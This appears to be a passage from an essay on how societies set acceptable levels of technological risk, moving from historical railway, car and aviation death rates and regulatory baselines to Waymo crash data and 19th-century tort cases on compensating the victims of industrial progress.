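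They also rated driving 3.0 on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), whereas Starr had classed motor vehicles as an involuntary risk. Both classifications make sense, because the car's victims include drivers, who chose to drive, and pedestrians, who didn't.

### How far accident rates fell

Early tolls were often very high. Oliphant (2014) reports in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England* that the railways killed some 1,300 people a year between 1872 and 1875, and over half the casualties were railway employees. Long records from the United States and world aviation show how much safer such technologies later became. The road figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the airline figures from a 2024 analysis by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, and the railway figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission for 1889 and the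 Federal Railroad Administration for recent years.

| Technology | Early rate | Recent rate | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US roads | 24 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles (1921) | 1.2 (2024) | 20-fold |
| Airlines worldwide | 1 passenger death per 350,000 boardings (1968–77) | 1 per 13.7 million (2018–22) | 40-fold |
| US railway workers | 1 death per 357 workers per year (1889) | Roughly 1 per 20,000 | 50-fold |

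Much of this improvement came from rules and equipment that could have been used earlier. American railwaymen used to stand between moving wagons to couple them by hand. In 1893 Congress ordered railways to fit automatic couplers and air brakes, and deaths from coupling fell steeply. Airlines gained more reliable engines, better training, and instruments that warn pilots when they are close to the ground or other aircraft. Investigators also published the causes of crashes so that other airlines could avoid repeating them.

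In 1966, Congress gave the federal government power to set vehicle safety standards. Divided highways, better emergency care and campaigns against drink-driving also made the roads safer. NHTSA has estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Seat belts don't make cars any less useful for travel, so people could have had cars without many of the earlier deaths.

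The comparison also depends on how risk is measured. American road deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 39,000 in 2024 because people drove some 60 times as many miles, even though driving a mile became about 20 times safer. An American's yearly risk of dying on the roads was about 12 in 100,000 in both years, with a peak of nearly 30 in 1937.

Anyone who treats the car as a precedent must say which year's car they mean, because a new machine that matched the death rate of 1921 would kill 20 times as many people per mile as the cars now on the road. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* defends technological progress but rejects past levels of risk as the starting point for new technology. According to the essay, learning from disasters reliably improved safety, but people had to die before safety measures were put in place. The essay says it is rational for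 people who now live with low background risk to demand that new technology start at a similar level of safety.

### Did people accept the deaths that cars caused?

Starr's method treats the spread of the car as evidence that people accepted its risks. The historian Peter Norton gives a different account in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before the 1920s, Americans generally regarded the street as a place where people could walk, trade and play. During that decade, cars killed more than 200,000 Americans, and in the cities most of the dead were pedestrians, many of them children.

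City residents did not accept these deaths as a normal part of transport. Newspapers portrayed drivers as killers, and safety campaigners held parades to mourn dead children. In 1922 Baltimore put up a temporary monument to 130 children who had died in accidents the year before. The following year, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law that would have required a mechanical device on every car to limit its speed to 25 miles an hour.

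Car dealers and motoring groups campaigned hard against the Cincinnati proposal, and voters defeated it by a wide margin. Norton argues that the threat of such laws led the industry to organise nationally and to blame careless pedestrians instead of speed. An industry association offered newspapers a free service that turned their reports of local crashes into articles, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Campaigners also spread the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant country person. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where pedestrians could cross, and other cities copied it. WNYC still used the word in its headline about Elaine Herzberg's death.

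The Cincinnati vote is the best evidence on the other side. Voters had a clear chance to make cars slower and safer, and they rejected it. By then many Americans owned a car or hoped to buy one, and they may have judged that speed was worth the danger. But the vote cannot show that the people most likely to die accepted the risk, because drivers and future drivers outnumbered them and children could not vote. The majority that accepted the car imposed much of the early danger on pedestrians who had protested against it.

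Norton's history also weakens Starr's reading of participation as acceptance. Once cars dominated the streets and cities had spread out to accommodate them, someone who disliked the danger could not restore the old street by refusing to drive. She would still face the traffic on foot, and might be safer inside a car. If she then bought one, her purchase would appear in the statistics as acceptance of the risk.

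### The argument from precedent

Even if AI is worth having, a particular unsafe way of developing it may not be. A defender of frontier AI might argue that the benefits of earlier technologies outweighed the many deaths they caused, and that AI is similar enough to justify its developers in imposing a similar toll. The benefits of railways, cars and electricity plausibly did outweigh the deaths, if the alternative is to have none of them. But the people of Cincinnati were choosing between fast cars and slower ones. The benefits of having cars at all do not show that the extra deaths from fast cars, or from cars without seat belts, were worth it.

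The list of precedents also leaves out failures. People who defend new technology mention electricity more often than asbestos insulation or lead paint. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, names both among the causes of modern injuries. He also cites a view among historians that disasters such as Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal made it impossible to equate technical progress with human progress. Someone who looks only at technologies still in use will overestimate the chance that the next one turns out well.

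This bias does not defeat the argument on its own. In a hypothetical set of ten new technologies, nine kill 1,000 people each and achieve nothing before society withdraws them, while the tenth kills 5,000 and saves 50,000. Someone who remembers only the tenth counts 5,000 deaths. The full record has 14,000, but trying all ten still saves far more people than it kills. That result depends on society being able to stop the nine failures at 1,000 deaths each. If just one of them killed 100,000 people before anyone could withdraw it, the total would be 113,000 deaths for the same 50,000 lives saved.

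Banning a harmful technology can take a long time to reduce deaths, even when the ban is widely supported. The cancers caused by asbestos typically appear decades after exposure. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but more than 5,000 people there still die each year from asbestos-related disease. Because of this delay, a technology can also spread widely while its death toll still looks low.

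Another difficulty is that some victims of earlier technologies had no say in the risks they faced. In 1852 a badly designed and poorly maintained dam collapsed above Holmfirth in Yorkshire and killed 78 people, and in 1864 another dam failed and flooded Sheffield, killing at least 238. These deaths cannot show that the victims, or others like them, consented to the risk. According to Oliphant, Parliament responded to the Holmfirth disaster by authorising new reservoirs only if the builders accepted a duty to compensate victims of any breach. Parliament therefore did not treat the usefulness of reservoirs as settling what their builders owed.

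Starr's findings limit how far defenders of AI can use past risks as a precedent. If people accept voluntary risks 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, the danger a skier or private pilot accepts is a poor guide to what a company may impose on bystanders. Critics have undermined the factor of 1,000, but even Otway and Cohen thought it matters whether people can avoid a risk. People who never use AI still cannot avoid the risk of an AI accident that affects everyone.

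The cube law would be an even weaker guide. If a developer promised ten times the benefit of an earlier technology, the cube law would allow 1,000 times the risk. A straight-line relation, like the one Otway and Cohen found for miners, would allow ten times the risk, and their sixth-power curve for involuntary risks would allow a million times. Each exponent comes from some version of the same small data set, and none of the activities in it could have killed everyone.

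People could also learn from most earlier accidents. Railways, cars and aircraft killed people in separate events, and after each one the survivors could find the cause and change the design. Fischhoff (2015), in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, points out that with innovations such as synthetic biology and geoengineering, people must often infer the effects long before they experience them. If the inferences are unsound, the harm may far exceed any expected benefit.

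A long period without a catastrophe reveals little about the risk of a rare one. Suppose a technology has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and nobody knows which. The chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is 95 per cent at the lower risk and still 61 per cent at the higher one, so such a record would be only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one. Cars, by contrast, killed 13,000 Americans in 1921, enough to show from a single year's deaths how dangerous they were.

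Many AI accidents will be ordinary. The Roots of Progress gives the example of simple software bugs in systems that control cars, power plants or factories. Engineers can investigate these much as they investigate air crashes. The record of earlier technologies, including the evidence that many early deaths were avoidable, is a reasonable guide to such accidents.

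## Should the baseline be fixed or should it move?

The usual reasons for letting a baseline move support tightening it, because better products appear, safety equipment gets cheaper, and people want more protection as they get richer. Since people usually want a fixed baseline to prevent loosening, a regulator can often satisfy both aims by tightening the baseline but never loosening it. The conflict is sharpest when a new machine breaches a fixed limit but is still safer than what people use now. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example.

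### New products often replace worse ones

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American regulators made life more dangerous by treating new risks more strictly than old ones. Under screening laws, he observed, a company had to prove that a new drug, pesticide, food additive or nuclear plant was safe before selling or operating it. For familiar dangers such as factory dust, agencies only set standards, and they had to prove that a significant risk existed before acting. Laws on old risks also usually limited the costs a standard could impose on industry, while screening laws rarely included such limits.

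In 1981, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a standard for cotton dust in textile mills, although the government expected about 15 per cent of workers to go on suffering from byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, could refuse a new food additive simply because its maker had not proved it safe.

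Huber's main objection was that most new products replace old ones. The FDA banned drink bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because small amounts of a carcinogen seeped into the drink. But glass soda bottles sometimes exploded, and before plastic bottles arrived they injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. The law did not let the FDA compare the two dangers. Huber proposed putting competing products under a single agency, which would ask whether each new one was safer than those it would replace.

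To illustrate his point, suppose an older technology kills 4 people per million each year, a new machine would kill 3, and the fixed limit is 1. In a country of 60 million, refusing the new machine would mean 60 more deaths a year for as long as people keep using the old technology. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power, which did not reduce demand for electricity and so led to more burning of coal. It adds that keeping the old technology is not always the more dangerous choice.

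A comparison can include only known dangers. In the 1930s, refrigerator manufacturers replaced ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people in their homes, with chlorofluorocarbons. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed Huber's test easily, but they later damaged the ozone layer. Huber claimed that new products were "almost uniformly safer" than old ones, but he supported this with examples, not a count. An old product has a record, which is a reason to ask for more evidence about a new one, even if both must reach the same level of safety.

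The people at risk may also change. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, a law-review article that discusses Huber's later work, objects that the distribution of risk matters as well as the total. If a new process saves 50 miners a year but kills 10 people who live near a factory, total deaths fall by 40 a year, but the factory's neighbours are worse off. Huber replied to objections of this kind that an agency that tried to weigh every such difference would never decide anything, and that under existing law this would keep new products off the market while old ones stayed on it. That may be true of agencies, but it doesn't explain why the neighbours should accept the added risk.

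### Richer people buy more safety

As people get richer, they are willing to pay more for safety. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 workers would each give up £20 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life for that group is £2 million, the total they would give up to prevent one expected death.

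Economists agree that this value rises with income but disagree about how fast. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, who pooled studies of wages in dangerous jobs in 2003, estimated that it rises by 5 to 6 per cent when income rises by 10 per cent. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who followed American wages from 1940 to 1980, put the rise at 15 to 17 per cent. If income doubles, a value of £2 million rises to about £3 million on the lower estimate and about £6 million on the higher one. A precaution that costs £5 million per death prevented would then be worth buying only on the higher estimate.

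Robert Hall and Charles Jones offered an explanation in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). In their model, each extra pound spent within a year adds less satisfaction than the last, while an extra year of life adds a full year's satisfaction. In a simple version, someone who consumes *c* a year gets yearly satisfaction of *b* − 1/*c*, where *b* is a constant. Extra spending adds satisfaction at a rate of 1/*c*² per pound, so the money value of an extra year is (*b* − 1/*c*) ÷ (1/*c*²) = *bc*² − *c*. If *b* is 5 and consumption is 1, an extra year is worth 4 times a year's consumption. If consumption doubles to 2, the extra year is worth 18, or 9 times a year's consumption.

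Hall and Jones used the model to explain why Americans spent a growing share of their income on health, and projected that the best share would probably exceed 30 per cent by 2050. They were studying medical care, not limits on technology, but if people value industrial safety in a similar way, a limit that suited people in the 1980s is too loose for their richer children.

Some critics of regulation doubt that richer people want more safety. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (a think tank that opposes much regulation), points out that the American generation that campaigned for stricter rules also experimented with dangerous drugs. But they chose those risks for themselves.

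A more serious worry is that strict limits cost money, and income itself protects health. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, quotes Huber's estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If he was right, a rule that makes people much poorer could kill more of them than it saves. The estimate may be too high, because good health also helps people earn more.

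A limit tied to income would also loosen in a depression and protect a poor town less than a rich one. Governments usually avoid the second problem by using one national figure for the value of a statistical life.

### A claim to safety that does not depend on others

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding serious injury matters more than providing benefits. Disability, disease and death damage abilities that a person needs whatever she wants from life, while most benefits help only if they suit her aims. Exceptional hand-eye coordination, for example, is vital to a tennis player but nearly useless to a law professor. Keating also objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one person accepting a loss now for a gain later, when some people suffer the injuries and others receive the gains.

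This view counts against a baseline that loosens for reasons that have nothing to do with the person at risk. The American nuclear safety goal, for example, loosened because more Americans were dying of drug overdoses. People living near a reactor needed their health as much as before, and they had done nothing to weaken their claim to it.

This objection counts much less against tightening the baseline. Keating describes three standards in American law. Under a "safe level" standard, such as the one for pesticide residues in food, a regulator must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. A "feasible" standard requires an industry to cut its risks as far as it can without endangering its own long-term survival. A cost-benefit standard requires precautions only until the next one would cost more than it saves. The feasible standard moves, since an industry can afford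 more as safety equipment improves, and Keating defends both this standard and the safe-level standard.

Fixed limits are also easier to plan for and to check. A company designing a power station to run for 40 years wants to know what standard it will have to meet, and a resident can check a published number without finding out how many people died of something else last year. A relative limit is only as good as the data on whatever it is measured against, and a competitor may own that data.

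A badly chosen fixed limit can be very expensive or fail. In 1972, Congress set a goal of ending all discharge of pollutants into American waters by 1985. An essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that even the interim standards for 1983 would cost $468 billion. The deadline passed, and factories still discharge pollutants under permits.

### How small steps add up

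Suppose a regulator lets each new product be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last, perhaps because tests cannot reliably detect a smaller difference. If every manufacturer uses the whole allowance, the risk after *n* new products is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Number of new products | Risk compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times |
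| 50 | 117 times |

Each approved product is only slightly riskier than the one already on sale, but the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the original. If the regulator compared every product with the original instead, the tenth could be no more than 1.1 times as risky. The total risk is even higher if old products stay in use, because someone exposed to all ten new products at once would face about 17.5 times the risk of the original.

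The same problem can arise in drug trials that aim to show only that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, effectiveness can decline step by step, a decline statisticians call "biocreep".

People may not notice such a decline because they forget where it began. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there, so the standard fell along with the stocks. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. By 1995, bluefin tuna had all but vanished from those waters. Forgetting can also raise standards. Few people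 who drive today would accept the death rate of 1921, because they have never lived with it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar drift inside an organisation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, on the flight that killed all seven people on board. The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. When gas did damage a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it, judged the damage acceptable and continued flying. Some later flights came back with worse damage, and the engineers took each safe return as evidence that they could tolerate it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Without breaking NASA's rules, the engineers had replaced a baseline of no damage with one based on the damage that earlier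 flights had survived.

Defenders of moving baselines can reply that these are faults of particular rules. A rule that each product must match the safest one so far does not let risk drift upward, provided tests can detect the difference. They can add that fixed limits go out of date, as HSE's limit for the public did when British roads became safer.

The best reply from supporters of a fixed limit is that officials have to announce any change to it and give reasons, and opponents can object. A limit tied to a statistic can loosen without anyone proposing the change, as the American nuclear goal did.

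### Combining a ceiling with a comparison

A regulator can set a fixed ceiling and also require each product to pass a relative test below it. Britain does this for industrial risks, through HSE's upper limits and the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator can also make the relative test a ratchet, which can tighten but never loosen. The table applies both ideas to the invented rule from earlier, that a machine may add no more than 4 per cent to accidental deaths, with a ceiling of 12 deaths per million people per year.

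| Accidental deaths per million | 4 per cent rule alone | With a ceiling of 12 | With a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100, after roads and hospitals improve | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 400, after a drug epidemic | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Some American laws allow standards to tighten but not loosen. The Department of Energy may not weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances. The Clean Air Act requires a new plant to control toxic air pollutants at least as well as the best similar plant does in practice.

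One drawback of a ratchet is that a lucky year can set the standard. A fleet of vehicles that causes two deaths a year on average has about a 14 per cent chance of causing none in a given year, and a ratchet that took that year as its reference would allow no deaths from then on. A regulator can reduce this problem by averaging over several years. Companies may also hold back improvements if beating this year's limit makes next year's stricter, as Soviet factory managers held back output to avoid higher production targets. Basing the limit on the best performance in the whole industry weakens this incentive, since no single company controls it.

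Huber's complaint also applies to any ratchet that covers only new products. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that stricter emission standards for new cars could increase pollution for some years, because higher prices led people to keep their old cars longer. The danger is greatest when the old product is much worse than the new one, which may be true of human-driven cars.

### Which driver should a self-driving car match?

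If everyone switched to cars that caused 80 per cent fewer deaths, an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads would fall from about 120 in a million to about 24. That is still 24 times the 1 in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. A regulator who applied HSE's level as a fixed limit would ban the safer cars and leave people with the more dangerous ones. Most of the debate is therefore about which human driver to compare the cars with.

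The average driver is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because a minority of drivers cause a large share of crashes. Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers are careful and have half the average crash risk per mile, while the other 10 per cent, who drink, speed or look at their phones, have 5.5 times the average. A self-driving car with a risk 20 per cent below the average would then be 60 per cent more dangerous than a careful driver. If driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking would prevent a fifth of a careful driver's crashes, the self-driving car would be twice as dangerous as a careful driver with those systems.

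A pedestrian is safer if this car replaces an average one, but a careful driver who gives up driving to ride in it is more at risk. The comparison with assisted drivers matters to a government deciding what to encourage, because the government could instead promote better braking systems in ordinary cars.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful driver as a baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads of Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The car in the example might meet the second aim but would fail the first. A car that drove as well as a careful person could still fail the second aim if it drew so many passengers off trains that traffic and deaths increased. The Act sets no crash rate, so officials still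 have to define "careful and competent" in measurable terms.

A standard tied to the average driver can also drift. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American rate of fatal crashes has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, without improving. The rate rose from 1.13 in 2018 to about 1.34 in 2022, so a rule that self-driving cars must match the average driver would have become nearly 20 per cent looser.

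### What the crash records show

Nearly all the useful evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. The main study by outsiders, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It leaves out motorways for both, where Waymo did not then carry passengers without a driver.

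Deciding what counted as a crash was difficult because Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and his colleagues therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower.

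The gap varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate.

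Waymo's own figures cover more driving. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average local drivers would have had over the same distance. It reported 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, with about 3 compared to about 58 expected for human drivers. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared to an expected 93. The company adjusted the human rates to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people do not report. Its method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff. The latest of these covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), found 79 per cent fewer injury crashes.

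Waymo does not give a separate result for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The cities in the data also have almost no snow.

Waymo's results by city show that a car can crash more often in one city than in another and still compare better with human drivers there. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the rates for human drivers were 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo could therefore report a reduction of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. A car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would pass a comparison with local drivers in San Francisco and fail it in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues, who counted police-reportable crashes of all kinds,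 found a larger gap between Waymo and human drivers in Phoenix than in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistency in what counts as police-reportable may explain the small gap in San Francisco.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of them, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its cars deploy their airbags whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. Empty cars cannot explain the low number of injured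 pedestrians either.

The average drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk or distracted. Waymo has also compared its system with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. The company says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. In 2022 its researchers instead simulated a small set of real fatal crashes in Arizona. The model of the attentive driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent, so Waymo's system had a third fewer collisions.

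Insurance claims provide evidence about newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern assistance systems. These figures imply that the recent models had about 20 per cent fewer such claims than cars in general, since Waymo's rate was 8 per cent of the general rate and 10 per cent of theirs.

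| Comparison group | Waymo's result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average local drivers | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | About 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues |
| Average local drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes | 271.3 million miles, Waymo |
| Drivers of recent models with assistance systems | 90% fewer bodily injury claims | 25.3 million miles, Swiss Re with Waymo |
| Model of a sober, attentive driver | A third fewer collisions | Simulations of a few fatal crashes by Waymo's researchers |

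Waymo's cars are very probably safer than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. They also compare well with people driving recent cars. It is much less certain that they are safer than a sober and attentive driver, because the only direct evidence is a small simulation by Waymo itself. The test under British law would be close to this last comparison.

A lower crash rate per mile makes the roads safer only if the cars replace enough human driving. At an 80 per cent reduction, each Waymo mile has a fifth of the crash risk of a human-driven mile, so total crashes fall if more than one in five Waymo miles replaces a mile that somebody would have driven. Empty miles between passengers, and trips that people would otherwise have made by train, do not count as replacements.

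### How much safer do people want them to be?

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a self-driving car that was only as safe as the average driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one.

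North Dakota University System's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* describes a survey by City, University of London in which 18 per cent of respondents were comfortable with self-driving cars that were as safe as the average driver. Another 61 per cent wanted the cars to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) attributed such demands largely to bias. In three studies with 4,566 participants, they found that people distrust algorithms and think they are better drivers than average, so a car has to be extremely safe before they will use it. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected self-driving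 cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. Huber had earlier made the same complaint about new and old risks.

Some of these demands are more reasonable than they look, because most drivers really are safer than average when a small minority causes many of the crashes. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of drivers would increase their own risk by switching to a car that is 20 per cent safer than average. People can also demand more of self-driving cars while being dissatisfied with human drivers. Streetsblog called the bar that human drivers set "way too low". But demanding a car that never causes a serious collision would keep more dangerous drivers on the road as long as nobody could build one.

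### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many deaths would result from waiting for safer self-driving cars. Across hundreds of possible futures, they compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths in any future they examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

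Early deployment did well in the model partly because cars already on the road improved with experience. Invented figures show how this effect can outweigh the lives that the early cars save directly. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and cars that are 10 per cent safer take over a tenth of all driving. They save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. Later cars are 90 per cent safer and take over half of all driving, which saves 18,000 lives a year, or 1,500 a month. If early experience brings those later cars forward by two months, it saves another 3,000 lives. If early crashes turn the public against the cars and delay the later ones by two months, 3,000 more people die, and early deployment causes a net loss of 1,000 lives.

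There is some evidence for the second possibility. Teoh and colleagues recount how two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. One killed Elaine Herzberg. In the other, in 2023, a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A careful-driver standard might have prevented at least the first crash, given what the NTSB concluded about an attentive operator.

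Kalra and Groves also counted only total deaths. A person killed by an early self-driving car might have lived if regulators had waited, even if more people would have died overall.

Waymo's cars already exceed a 75 per cent threshold for injuries, but nobody yet knows whether they do for deaths, which Kalra and Groves modelled. For most other companies, regulators cannot apply even the 10 per cent threshold to crashes on the road, because American law requires these companies to report their crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

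## Where does the argument that progress compensates its victims come from?

A New York judge stated the argument in 1873 to explain why a man could not recover his losses without proving fault after a flying boiler wrecked his buildings. English judges had already disagreed about the same question for years, and economists and lawyers have since restated the argument. The versions differ over whether the victim is compensated by the benefits of the technology that harmed her, by the benefits of technology in general, or by her own right to impose similar risks on others.

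### The boiler at Schuylerville

On the night of 13 February 1864, a boiler exploded at a paper mill in Schuylerville, a village in Saratoga County, New York. The boiler, which the mill used to boil straw, was nearly 30 feet long and weighed about 27,000 pounds with its fixtures. According to Potter, in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1868), the explosion threw it some 300 feet across the land of a neighbour, Harvey Losee, where it almost entirely demolished five or six stores, shops and dwellings. Losee sued the Saratoga Paper Company, two of its directors, and the makers of the boiler.

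Potter, the judge at the first trial, held that Losee did not have to prove negligence by the company or its directors. He thought the company could lawfully run a paper mill but not throw a boiler onto a neighbour's land, however careful its owners had been. He argued that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who set the cause in motion. He made an exception for railways and others acting under authority from the legislature, but the paper company had no such authority. His colleagues overruled him and ordered a second trial, where the jury found the company negligent and cleared the two directors.

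Losee still maintained that the directors were liable without negligence, and the case reached the Commission of Appeals, a temporary court New York had created to clear a backlog. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), Earl ruled against him, and the other commissioners agreed. Earl reasoned that people who join a civilised society give up some natural rights but gain more because everyone else gives up the same ones. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and an owner who manages them properly is not responsible for damage that they "accidentally and unavoidably" do to a neighbour. The neighbour "receives his compensation for such damage by the general good, in which he shares", and also by "the right which he has to place the same things upon his lands".

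The passage thus combines two versions of the argument. In the first, the "general good" comes from industry as a whole, so Losee's share did not depend on whether he bought the mill's paper. In the second, the benefit is the right to install a boiler of his own. A person can have one benefit without the other. A labourer who owns no land, for example, can buy cheaper factory goods but has nowhere to put a boiler. Earl did not try to show that either benefit was worth as much to Losee as his buildings. Losee's neighbours also shared in the general good, without losing their buildings.

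Earl's claim was narrower than the famous sentence suggests. He agreed that a company must pay, however careful it was, if it blasts rock onto a neighbour's house or keeps water in a canal knowing it will flood his land, because the damage is the necessary result of what the company is doing. Owners also had to pay for nuisances and for negligence. Earl therefore used the general good to excuse only accidents that happened despite reasonable care. His argument for excusing them rested partly on consistency, since American courts already refused damages to people injured by pure accident, and he thought it illogical to protect a building better than a person.

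Losee won a verdict against the company, but he had no claim against the boiler's makers. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), Lott recorded testimony tending to show that the makers had built the boiler improperly and of poor iron. The court held that they owed a duty only to the company that bought it. Better iron might have prevented the explosion, so the ruling for the makers did not depend on the accident being unavoidable.

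### If the public gains, the gains can pay

Eleven years before Earl's ruling, the English judge George Bramwell also started from the public benefits of industry but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a landowner who burned bricks had caused a nuisance to his neighbours, and the court held that choosing a suitable spot for the work was no defence. Bramwell also argued that the public is only the individuals who make it up, so an activity benefits the public only if some people gain more than others lose. The gainers can then pay the losers and still come out ahead, and he thought they ought to. If their gains would not cover the payment, he reasoned, the activity does not benefit the public.

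His example was a railway that burns down a wood. Suppose that running trains for a year earns the company £10,000 before it pays for any fires, and that sparks destroy a wood worth £3,000. If the company owned the wood, it would still run the trains, so it should pay the actual owner £3,000 and keep £7,000. If the wood is worth £12,000, the trains destroy more than they earn. A company that owned the wood would stop running them, but one that could burn other people's woods without paying would carry on. This reasoning assumes that the company collects the full benefit of the trains in fares, and the makers of some products cannot collect the full benefit of what they sell.

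In *Railway Sparks*, Wilde (2019) traces the example to a case Bramwell had judged, in which sparks from a Taff Vale Railway locomotive destroyed eight acres of woodland. The legal historian Brian Simpson thought fairness was the main motive for Bramwell, who believed a company enriched itself unjustly if it profited without paying for the damage. Wilde agrees that Bramwell did not judge cases as a modern economist would, but thinks economics probably played some part, since Bramwell took a keen interest in the subject.

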